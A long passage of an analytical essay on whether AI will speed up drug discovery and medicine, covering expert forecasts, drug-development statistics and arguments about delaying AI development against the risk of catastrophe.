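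A strict reading of these terms excludes both zasocitinib and rentosertib, because researchers had found both compounds by early 2021. If a company started looking for a drug in 2023, found one in 18 months, as Insilico did, and then needed the usual ten years for testing and review, the drug would reach the market in about 2034. On that timeline, the experts' 5% forecast for 2030 looks too high. But LEAP reports that most panellists with high forecasts interpreted the label broadly, and one assumed that earlier machine learning would count. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the question means.

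One panellist assumed that 9% of drugs entering trials were AI-discovered, and so expected slightly more than 9% of newly approved drugs to be AI-discovered ten years later. The panellist had probably misread the question's background notes, which said that about 9% of known AI drug programmes (15 out of 160) had reached trials.

Superforecasters are usually a little more cautious than the experts, but their forecast for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales in 2040 was almost twice as high. Many of the panellists with high forecasts thought that AI would by then be a standard tool for finding drugs. They may well be right, but a high share would not show that medical progress had sped up. The share would be 100% if every company used AI to find every drug, even if the drugs arrived no sooner and worked no better than before. A single best-selling AI-discovered drug could also raise the share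 a great deal.

The question about papers has the same weakness. It counts a paper as "AI-engaged" if the abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords, so it measures how often researchers mention AI, not what they achieve with it. Some panellists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become too ordinary to mention, as computers are now.

### The "rapid progress" scenario

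The panel's first survey included a question that comes closer to Amodei's forecast. It described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI reviews literature and analyses data, but people still make almost all the breakthroughs.
- **Moderate progress:** automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technologies.
- **Rapid progress:** AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months, and create "game-changing technologies" such as cancer cures tailored to the patient.

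The scenarios cover far more than science. In the rapid one, AI can also write prize-winning novels, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so regulation could keep the cures from patients even in the rapid one.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030.

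A predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. Similarly, an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 20% for the rapid scenario, because he or she expected a fifth of the panel to call the progress rapid.

The institute corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because it can count them in 2030 and reward the most accurate forecasts, whereas people might never agree on which scenario came true. But some panellists probably thought they were being asked how likely each scenario was and answered that instead, as one superforecaster later said he had. The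 23% is therefore hard to interpret, and it is not the experts' probability that AI will be doing years of research in weeks by 2030.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress had no scenario to choose.

### Scoring the mathematics forecast

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the science survey closed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second Millennium Prize problem to be solved. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together. Substantial help from AI is enough for the panel's question, but a majority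 of five specialist mathematicians would have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI. If they decided against Navier–Stokes because of the dispute over credit, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced two months later might still qualify.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The median expert gave a 20% chance for 2030, so that forecast will score (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the answer is yes.

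The table also scores Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's report. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Deadline | Median expert | Score if yes | Score if no | Mayland | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
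| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the answer is yes for all three dates, the median expert's average score is 0.54 and Mayland's is 0.45, both worse than the score for forecasting 50% every time.

However, the answer for 2027 may officially be no. The question requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone has found a solution. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, Clay considers awarding a prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance, which can't happen before late 2028. If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for Clay to finish this process, the average scores improve to 0.27 for the median expert and 0.13 for Mayland,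 assuming the answer is yes for the two later dates. Mayland chose 2% for 2027 because he had read Clay's rules. But the panel's question doesn't explicitly require Clay to award the prize, so an earlier statement from Clay might be enough.

Forecasters elsewhere were also too cautious. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38% in November 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

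Hassabis did better than most of them. In January 2025 he said DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. A rival company did it after 20 months. The president of the Clay institute said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems. Company leaders have an interest in making bold predictions, but they also see unpublished results, which apparently helped Hassabis here.

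### Why this says little about medicine

One outcome can't show whether forecasters are reliable, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. The three deadlines aren't three separate tests, since they all concern the same event.

The Navier–Stokes problem may also have been unusually ready for a solution. The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed" the equations could produce infinite speeds. Opinion had begun to shift after work by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo in 2013. Few economists or policy researchers on the panel probably knew this.

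There is better evidence that experts underestimate AI on tasks that a computer can mark. In a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five problems out of 15, but the institute had earlier found the same tendency on three other tests.

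The median expert could be just as wrong about how soon AI will be able to design excellent drugs. But the panel's forecasts about medicine also depend on laboratory work and trials, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites as reasons why better AI does not automatically lead to scientific progress. If an AI invented a cure in 2030 that the experts had expected in 2040, patients could get it up to ten years sooner, but they would still have to wait for the trials. The mathematics question tests only forecasts of what AI can do, and a forecaster who is too pessimistic about that can still be too optimistic about trials.

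### The June 2026 update

The panel's expectations rose slightly in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from the previous summer. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed.

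The survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If the panel did agree by then, the median expert thought it was as likely to do so by 2050 as later. Superforecasters put that midpoint at 2047.

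The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. If that chance rises steadily between the dates the experts gave, it would pass 50% only in the late 2050s.

This definition covers every desk job from law to accounting, whereas Amodei's powerful AI has to be smarter than a Nobel laureate, but only in most relevant fields. Still, if powerful AI arrived in 2050, his compressed century would end between 2055 and 2060, about two decades after the date in his video.

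The experts made these forecasts before OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, and some may since have changed their minds. They had reason to even before the survey closed, because one of their forecasts for the end of 2026 had nearly come true. The median expert predicted that the best model would by then complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

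### A public question about AI-discovered drugs

On Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, the drug company Roche asked how many of Insilico's drug candidates would have entered Phase 3 by 30 September 2025. The question counted only candidates that Insilico had identified with its AI platforms and announced as being in Phase 3. Rentosertib, the company's lead candidate, did not treat its first Phase 3 patient until about a year after the deadline, so the answer was probably zero.

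This question has a clearer test than the panel's question about drug sales, because a company either announces a Phase 3 trial or doesn't. But it covers one company over a short period, and starting Phase 3 doesn't show whether a drug works.

### Whether AI can forecast science

AI models might be good at predicting scientific progress because they are trained on far more papers than any expert has read. Sean Wu and his co-workers tested six leading models on 4,760 real breakthroughs. They limited each model to information from before the breakthrough, so that it could not simply recall the discovery from its training data.

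The models could recognise scientific advances but could not reliably forecast them. Giving them more of the earlier literature helped, but they still did much worse than when they had access to later information. This gap was wider for advances that later became highly cited. The models were also right less often than their stated probabilities implied.

These results don't rule out AI making discoveries. Predicting what other laboratories will find also means guessing who will get funding and whose experiments will work, and a good scientist might be bad at that. But a model overconfident about future results could waste a lot of laboratory time if it chose which experiments to run.

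*PreScience* (2026), from the American AI research institute Ai2, examines separately whether AI can predict who will work together on a paper, which earlier research they will build on, what they will contribute and how much attention the paper will get. Separating these predictions would help to show whether a model's failures come from errors about the science or about the scientists.

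## How to tell whether AI is speeding up medicine

If AI were speeding up medicine, statistics on drug development should eventually show it, but so far they show very little. Andreas Bender and his co-authors asked in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity figures. Their answer, as co-author Shaywitz (2026) summarises it in *AI in Drug R&D*, is that evidence of any effect on patients is still disappointingly limited. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase 2.

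Approvals take so long that it makes sense to look for earlier signs. Unfortunately, the measures that change first prove the least.

### From the earliest sign to the best proof

Most of the figures in the table come from two companies that track drug development. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) counts the drugs in Citeline's database at each stage of development, and the IQVIA Institute counts launches and measures how long trials take. The figures on papers come from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

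| Measure, earliest first | Data source | Latest value | Trend | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use AI | OpenAlex, a database of papers | 0.75% of natural science papers since 1980, and far more of recent ones | Share in biology up about 52-fold since 1980 | Shows use, not results |
| Time from target to candidate | Company statements | 13 months at Insilico, 2.5–4 years across the industry | Shorter at AI companies | Companies start the clock at different points |
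| Candidates entering trials | Citeline | 4,061 drugs in Phase 1 in January 2026 | Up 2.7% in a year | More candidates may only lengthen the queue |
| Phase 2 pass rate | Citeline, and counts of AI-discovered drugs | 28% for all drugs, 4 out of 10 for AI-discovered ones | No clear trend for AI-discovered drugs | Too few results, and perhaps easier targets |
| Time from first human dose to approval | IQVIA | 10 years in 2025 | 9.7 in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 | Reflects decisions made up to ten years earlier |
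| Approvals and cost per approval | IQVIA and Deloitte | 79 launches worldwide in 2025; $2.67 billion per drug at the largest companies | Launches fluctuate, costs rise | Counts a marginal drug the same as a cure |
| Deaths and healthy years | Death records and the World Health Organization | 61.9 years of healthy life expectancy worldwide in 2021 | Up from 58.1 in 2000, but 1.5 lower than in 2019 | Smoking or a pandemic can outweigh any drug |

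A change over a single year can mislead. Levy's *IQVIA 2025 report sizes up trends in new drug launches, other areas* gives 79 launches in 2025, well up from 65 in 2024 but slightly below the 80 in 2023. Comparing cost estimates can mislead too. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites an older estimate of $2.6 billion per drug, about three times the figure from Sertkaya and colleagues. The estimates differ because they are based on different methods and different companies' drugs, not because costs fell.

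Even people at the same company can read the same data differently. An IQVIA executive wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that clinical development became more productive in 2025, though he called the gains fragile. But according to the IQVIA Institute's summary, the earlier improvement did not last.

Finding a candidate quickly also doesn't mean a company will soon have a drug in trials. IntuitionLabs describes an analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference, in which the median AI company took 6.5 years from founding to its first Phase 1 trial. Much of that time presumably went into building the software, so later drugs should come faster.

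### Why more candidates may not mean more medicines

Suppose the industry can start trials of 1,000 drug candidates a year and laboratories produce that many. AI then doubles the supply, but hospitals, patients and trial budgets do not increase. After five years, 5,000 candidates are waiting and the number of approvals has not changed. If companies test candidates in order of arrival, a new one waits five years for its first trial, which is probably longer than the time AI saved in the laboratory.

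Companies would test the most promising candidates first, and approvals would rise if they could identify them. The value of more candidates therefore depends on predictive validity. Shaywitz notes that public databases already list more than a million compounds known to act on a biological target, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

There is no sign yet of a surge in new drug candidates. Citeline added 4,488 to its database in 2025, slightly fewer than the 4,546 it added in 2024, though Lloyd points out that large companies tend to keep early projects secret.

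The number of drugs in Phase 2 rose by 9.1% in a year, to 3,913, which Lloyd considers very good news. He may be right, but the number of drugs in a phase is roughly the number that enter each year multiplied by the years they stay. Phase 2 lasts about 27 months, so keeping each drug there two and a half months longer would also raise the count by about 9%. Some of the growth probably does come from more drugs entering, because companies started more Phase 2 trials for cancer and immune diseases in 2025.

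### How many Phase 2 results it would take

The Phase 2 pass rate is the earliest measure that gives much evidence of whether drugs work. Bender's team calculated that raising success rates around this stage would do more for the industry than an equivalent improvement elsewhere.

Suppose 30% of ordinary drugs pass Phase 2, and AI raises the rate to 40%. If analysts knew the 30% exactly, the number of results they would need is:

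**n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²**

p₀ is the usual pass rate and p₁ is the rate with AI. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for 5% significance and 80% power. The result is (0.898 + 0.412)² ÷ 0.01, or about 170 drugs. If analysts have to estimate both rates by comparing two groups, they need about 355 drugs in each.

| True pass rate with AI | Results needed, against a fixed 30% | Results needed in each of two groups |
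|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 | 355 |
| 50% | 44 | 93 |
| 60% | 20 | 42 |

Treating the baseline as fixed is optimistic because published estimates of the usual rate range from 28% to 36%. Detecting a true rate of 40% would take about 115 results if the usual rate is 28%, but more than 1,100 if it is 36%.

Jayatunga and colleagues had only ten Phase 2 results. The newer analysis described by IntuitionLabs found that 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered trials, 60 had completed Phase 1, and only eight had completed Phase 2. It has fewer Phase 2 results than the older count, probably because the two define an AI drug differently. Roland, also using a small sample, found that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 75% of the time over the latest three years, but did no better than their peers in Phase 2.

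By a rough estimate, there will be 170 Phase 2 results sometime between 2031 and 2039. Jayatunga and colleagues found that 75 AI-discovered drugs had entered trials by the end of 2023, and counts for 2026 range from 117 to more than 173. Taken at face value, these counts imply that 17 to 44 such drugs enter trials each year. If three-quarters pass Phase 1, 13 to 33 a year will go on to produce a Phase 2 result, and the 160 results still needed would take 5 to 12 years. Some of the apparent growth may only reflect looser definitions of "AI-discovered", in which case it would take longer.

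If the pass rate doubled to 60%, the change would be much easier to detect. Twenty results would be enough, and they could be available by the end of 2027. But any result will reflect the older AI used to design the drug. A drug that finishes Phase 2 in 2031 will probably have entered trials in 2027, so its designers will have used AI from 2026 or earlier.

### Other explanations for a change

Even a clear improvement might have nothing to do with AI. China accounted for 31% of the places where companies started Phase 1 trials in 2025, compared with 27% for the United States, according to IQVIA testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Worldwide, the number of new trials rose by 1.3% in the first quarter of 2026, Pharmaceutical Technology (2026) reports. A third of them were in China, where the number grew by 6.5%, so it must have fallen by about 1% elsewhere. China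 also affects counts of drug launches, since 30 of the 79 new drugs in 2025 reached the market only there.

New rules could also shorten development or raise the number of approvals. IQVIA supports letting American companies start human trials with less preparatory data, but it told Congress that this would postpone some scientific questions. Without more advice from the FDA along the way, companies might start more trials but face expensive rework later, which would improve the early measures and worsen the later ones.

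The new obesity and diabetes drugs, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1 and account for most of the recent recovery in the largest companies' returns. Regulators first approved semaglutide in 2017, so today's AI did not contribute to its success. Companies developing similar drugs now have a proven target. Medicines for metabolic disorders make up 5% of drugs in development but 13% of those awaiting approval, according to the Government of Canada's *Meds Pipeline Monitor 2026* (2026).

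Trial success rates can change a lot for reasons other than AI. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average success rate of 42% for one group of diseases, up from 31% a year earlier. AI-discovered drugs are far too rare to explain that increase. The group includes only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, which tends to select diseases whose trials did well that year.

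### Fairer comparisons

The best test would compare AI-discovered drugs with ordinary drugs for the same target and disease, from companies of similar size. Roland matched companies by size but does not report matching the targets, and the largest group of AI programmes in that analysis used AI to design molecules for known targets. There should be plenty of matches, since Daphne Koller of Insitro found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. With three ordinary drugs for each AI-discovered one, about 245 AI-discovered drugs would be enough to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 30% one.

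Comparing AI-designed drugs with other drugs that act on the same targets would show whether AI designs better molecules, but it would hide any skill AI has at choosing targets. To test that skill, analysts could compare new targets chosen by AI with other new targets backed by equally good genetic evidence.

Another approach is to compare companies that adopted AI early with those that hadn't yet adopted it. Suppose the pass rate rises from 28% to 36% in the first group and from 28% to 33% in the second. The early adopters' rate would probably have risen five points anyway, so AI would account for the other three. This works only if the early adopters weren't also improving for other reasons, such as having more money. Analysts would also have to sort drugs by when their design began, because a company that adopts AI today will still be testing its older drugs for years.

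Someone should record AI's role in developing a drug before the drug's first trial. Otherwise, companies and journalists can credit AI when the drug succeeds and leave it out when the drug fails.

### More papers, narrower topics

There is much more data on scientists than on drugs. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers since 1980 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior researchers.

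Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, and they conclude that AI itself contributes to it. These scientists could still differ in ambition or funding, so AI's true effect may be well below threefold. Most of the study period also predates language models.

To measure breadth, the team placed each paper on a mathematical map, with papers on similar subjects close together. The 4.6% narrowing means that batches of AI papers covered 4.6% less of the map than batches of other papers. Science as a whole has not narrowed by that much, because AI papers were less than 1% of the total. But the pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and the availability of data seemed to explain much of it. If the same is true of drug research, AI could produce many more papers about well-studied targets and few about the diseases that most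 need new ideas.

The most striking evidence that AI speeds up discovery turned out to be unreliable. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly ordered waves. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's failure is not evidence that AI doesn't help scientists. Introducing a tool in random waves is still a good way to measure its effect, but other researchers need to be able to inspect the data.

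### What each side should expect

In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026) is optimistic about AI in drug discovery but says that curing most diseases in ten years is "just not going to happen". Few people on either side have made numerical predictions for the years in between, so most entries in the table below are inferences from their broader claims. The optimistic column assumes that powerful AI arrives by early 2027, and its predictions move back if AI that powerful arrives later. The sceptical column draws on forecasts by Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and on the IQVIA Institute's estimate that companies will launch 70 to 80 new drugs a year until 2030.

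Both sides expect AI to speed up the search for drug candidates, so a faster search would do little to show which side is right. A better test is to follow drugs whose design begins in 2027 or later. With an 18-month search and the usual time for animal tests, Phase 1 and Phase 2, the first of these drugs would have Phase 2 results in late 2034. If dozens have Phase 2 results by 2030, the sceptics are wrong about how much of the process AI can shorten.

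| By the end of | Measure | December 2026 | Optimistic view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Typical time from target to candidate | 2.5–4 years | Under a year | About two years |
| 2028 | Drugs designed from 2027 onwards that have entered human trials | None | Dozens | Few or none |
| 2030 | Drugs designed from 2027 onwards with Phase 2 results | None | Dozens, most of them successful | Almost none |
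| 2030 | New drugs launched worldwide each year | 79 in 2025 | Well over 100 | 70–80 |
| 2035 | Average time to develop a drug | About 12 years | Under three years | About eight years |
| 2035 | US cancer death rate | Falling by 1.3–2% a year | Less than half the 2026 rate | 11–17% below the 2026 rate |

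## Promised cures as an argument against slowing AI

If AI is about to cure most diseases, slowing it down will mean more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If powerful AI would lead to cures that prevent half of these deaths, and governments delay it by a year, roughly 30 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody could identify them, so no politician would have to face their families. Tristan Harris explains on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that supporters of faster AI call this the invisible graveyard. Harris lost his mother to cancer and understands the appeal of the argument, but he questions whether AI can deliver the promised cures.

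The argument deserves serious consideration even from people who doubt the ten-year deadline, because a cure that takes 30 years would also save more people if it came a year sooner.

### Different premises

The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument most bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He added that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

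Andreessen's conclusion follows only if AI kills few people. A second article in Fortune (2023) raised the question of the lives AI might end. Calling delay murder doesn't help his case, because anyone who thinks failing to save people is murder should think at least as badly of releasing an AI that kills them.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may be worth building even though it might kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would either kill them all immediately or keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is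 the chance that it kills everyone, so x can be as high as 97%.

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. The model also counts only people alive today and compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

Average life expectancy is a poor guide to what people would choose. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient risks only their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom also expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for those who are young and comfortable.

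American politicians promise the cures without doing any such calculation. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) collects several examples. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum listed "curing cancer" among the "wonderful things that can come from AI", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said AI could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions. Neither remark mentions a slowdown, but if voters believe such promises, any restriction on AI will look like a threat to those cures.

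### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A simple calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. The 30 million deaths are about half of all deaths in a year, or two-thirds of those from cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases, which OpenAI puts at 74% of the total. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the only benefit of waiting is a lower chance that AI kills everyone, the delay breaks even when:

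**fall in the risk = lives lost to the delay ÷ people alive**

To save as many lives on average as it lost, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone's death by 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. It would save more than it lost if it cut that chance from 10% to 9.5%, but not if it cut it only to 9.8%. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 3.7 points.

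| Assumption | Calculation | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cures would save 30 million lives a year | 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion | 0.37 |
| Cures would save 10 million, about as many as cancer kills | 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion | 0.12 |
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion | 0.76 |
| Count years: each person saved gains 10, and the average person has 40 left | 300 million ÷ 328 billion | 0.09 |
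| Count years: AI gives everyone 1,400 | 42 billion ÷ 11.5 trillion | 0.37 |
| Also count 100 billion people not yet born | 30 million ÷ 108.2 billion | 0.03 |

Counting years instead of lives usually favours delay, because most people who die of disease are old and would gain fewer years from a cure than the average person would lose in a catastrophe. If AI could also reverse ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.37.

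The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from living, while a late cure would not. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself showed that this view can justify very long delays if they make extinction less likely. Some supporters of faster AI object that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of its own. A reader who accepts these objections can ignore the last row, but not the others.

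A catastrophe would also prevent the cures, so delay causes fewer extra deaths on average when the risk is high. If AI has an even chance of killing everyone, a year's delay causes only 15 million extra deaths on average, because in half of all cases the 30 million would have died anyway. The threshold must therefore be multiplied by the chance that AI does not kill everyone.

| Chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives on schedule | Fall needed from a year's delay | Share of the risk this represents |
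|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 points | 36% |
| 10% | 0.33 points | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.18 points | 0.4% |

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. Someone who agrees should support a year's delay even if it removes only 1/200 of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support the delay only if it removes more than a third of the risk, which is a large share for one year's work. But a high risk doesn't justify a delay if safety researchers make no use of the time, and nobody has measured how much they would achieve in a year.

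### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculates the best length of a delay. In his model, people die at a constant rate while they wait, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

**t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p₀ is the risk if AI launches today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is how fast the risk falls. A result below zero means waiting has no net benefit.

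If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is zero when research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about nine years when it removes 10%, and about four years when it removes half. Long waits make sense only between the extremes, because very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting and very fast research soon removes most of it.

But the model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean 205 million deaths annually, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years, but real death rates are low in youth and rise with age. Using today's actual death rate in the formula lengthens the nine-year wait to about 20 years. The best answer is somewhere between the two, because the people alive now will die at a higher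 rate as they age.

Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument is much less favourable to unrestricted development than Andreessen's, even though he accepts far higher risks.

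### If trials set the pace

Even if trials are slow, delaying AI by a year would still delay a cure by a year. If AI designs a cure in 2028 and testing takes ten years, patients get it in 2038. If AI designs it in 2029, they get it in 2039. But with trials this slow, the lives at stake are those of people who would die in the late 2030s, since faster AI could not save many of the 170,000 people who die today.

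A delay in AI does less harm if cures would have had to wait for something else anyway. Biohub hopes to have accurate models of cells by late 2031. A cure that depends on those models would arrive no later if powerful AI came in 2030 instead of 2029. If AI would produce more drug candidates than hospitals can test, a delay would mainly leave fewer candidates waiting for trials. If, for such reasons, a year's delay in AI postpones cures by only four months on average, it leads to 10 million deaths instead of 30 million, and the threshold falls to 0.12 points. But if AI would also have sped up the trials or the collection of data, a delay postpones those improvements too.

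The computer scientist Emma Pierson, who carries a mutation that raises her risk of cancer, argued against rushing AI development in an *Atlantic* essay. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she expects AI to help cancer research, but not to cure the disease soon enough to outweigh the wider risks. She cites bottlenecks such as clinical trials, the limited supply of biological data and the ethical limits on experimenting on people.

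Bostrom partly agrees. He expects AI just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because treatments must go through trials and then be distributed worldwide. Yet his models assume that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence launches. Superintelligence might avoid some of these delays, but getting treatments to patients would still take time.

Faster trials could save as many lives as faster AI without making AI more dangerous. If reforms cut two years from testing while regulation delayed AI by one, patients would get each cure a year sooner than they would with today's trial rules and no AI delay. The reforms would also speed up drugs designed without AI, and could help patients before powerful AI exists. Wider use of existing treatments, such as the pills for hepatitis C, could help even sooner.

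### Slowing only general AI

The second Fortune article also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. Most proposals to slow AI apply to the most capable general systems. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. In a comment published with the statement, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever predicted enormous benefits, including cures for diseases, and called for tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities".

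Governments could in principle slow general systems while specialised tools such as AlphaFold continue to improve. How much medical progress this would preserve depends on whose forecast is right. As Demsas explains, Hassabis's hopes for cancer rest on tools that predict protein structures and speed up drug discovery, while Amodei's rest on models that build better models until one can solve almost any problem. Slowing only general systems would therefore delay most of the progress Amodei describes but little of what Hassabis describes.

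Opponents of a slowdown reply that general systems would do the most for medicine because they could take over so many jobs, and that the same versatility makes them dangerous. They are probably right about systems that could do all of a biologist's work. But researchers used specialised tools for much of the work on the AI-discovered drugs now in trials, and scientists could keep using existing general models if the development of new ones slowed. If specialised tools and today's models could together provide half the expected benefit, a year's delay would result in 15 million deaths and would have to reduce the risk by 0.18 percentage points to offset them.

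Specialised tools can be dangerous too. A model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin, so a sensible policy would consider what a system can do as well as how general it is.

### Whether a pause would end, and who would keep going

A temporary pause might become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks AI development is unlikely to stop for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

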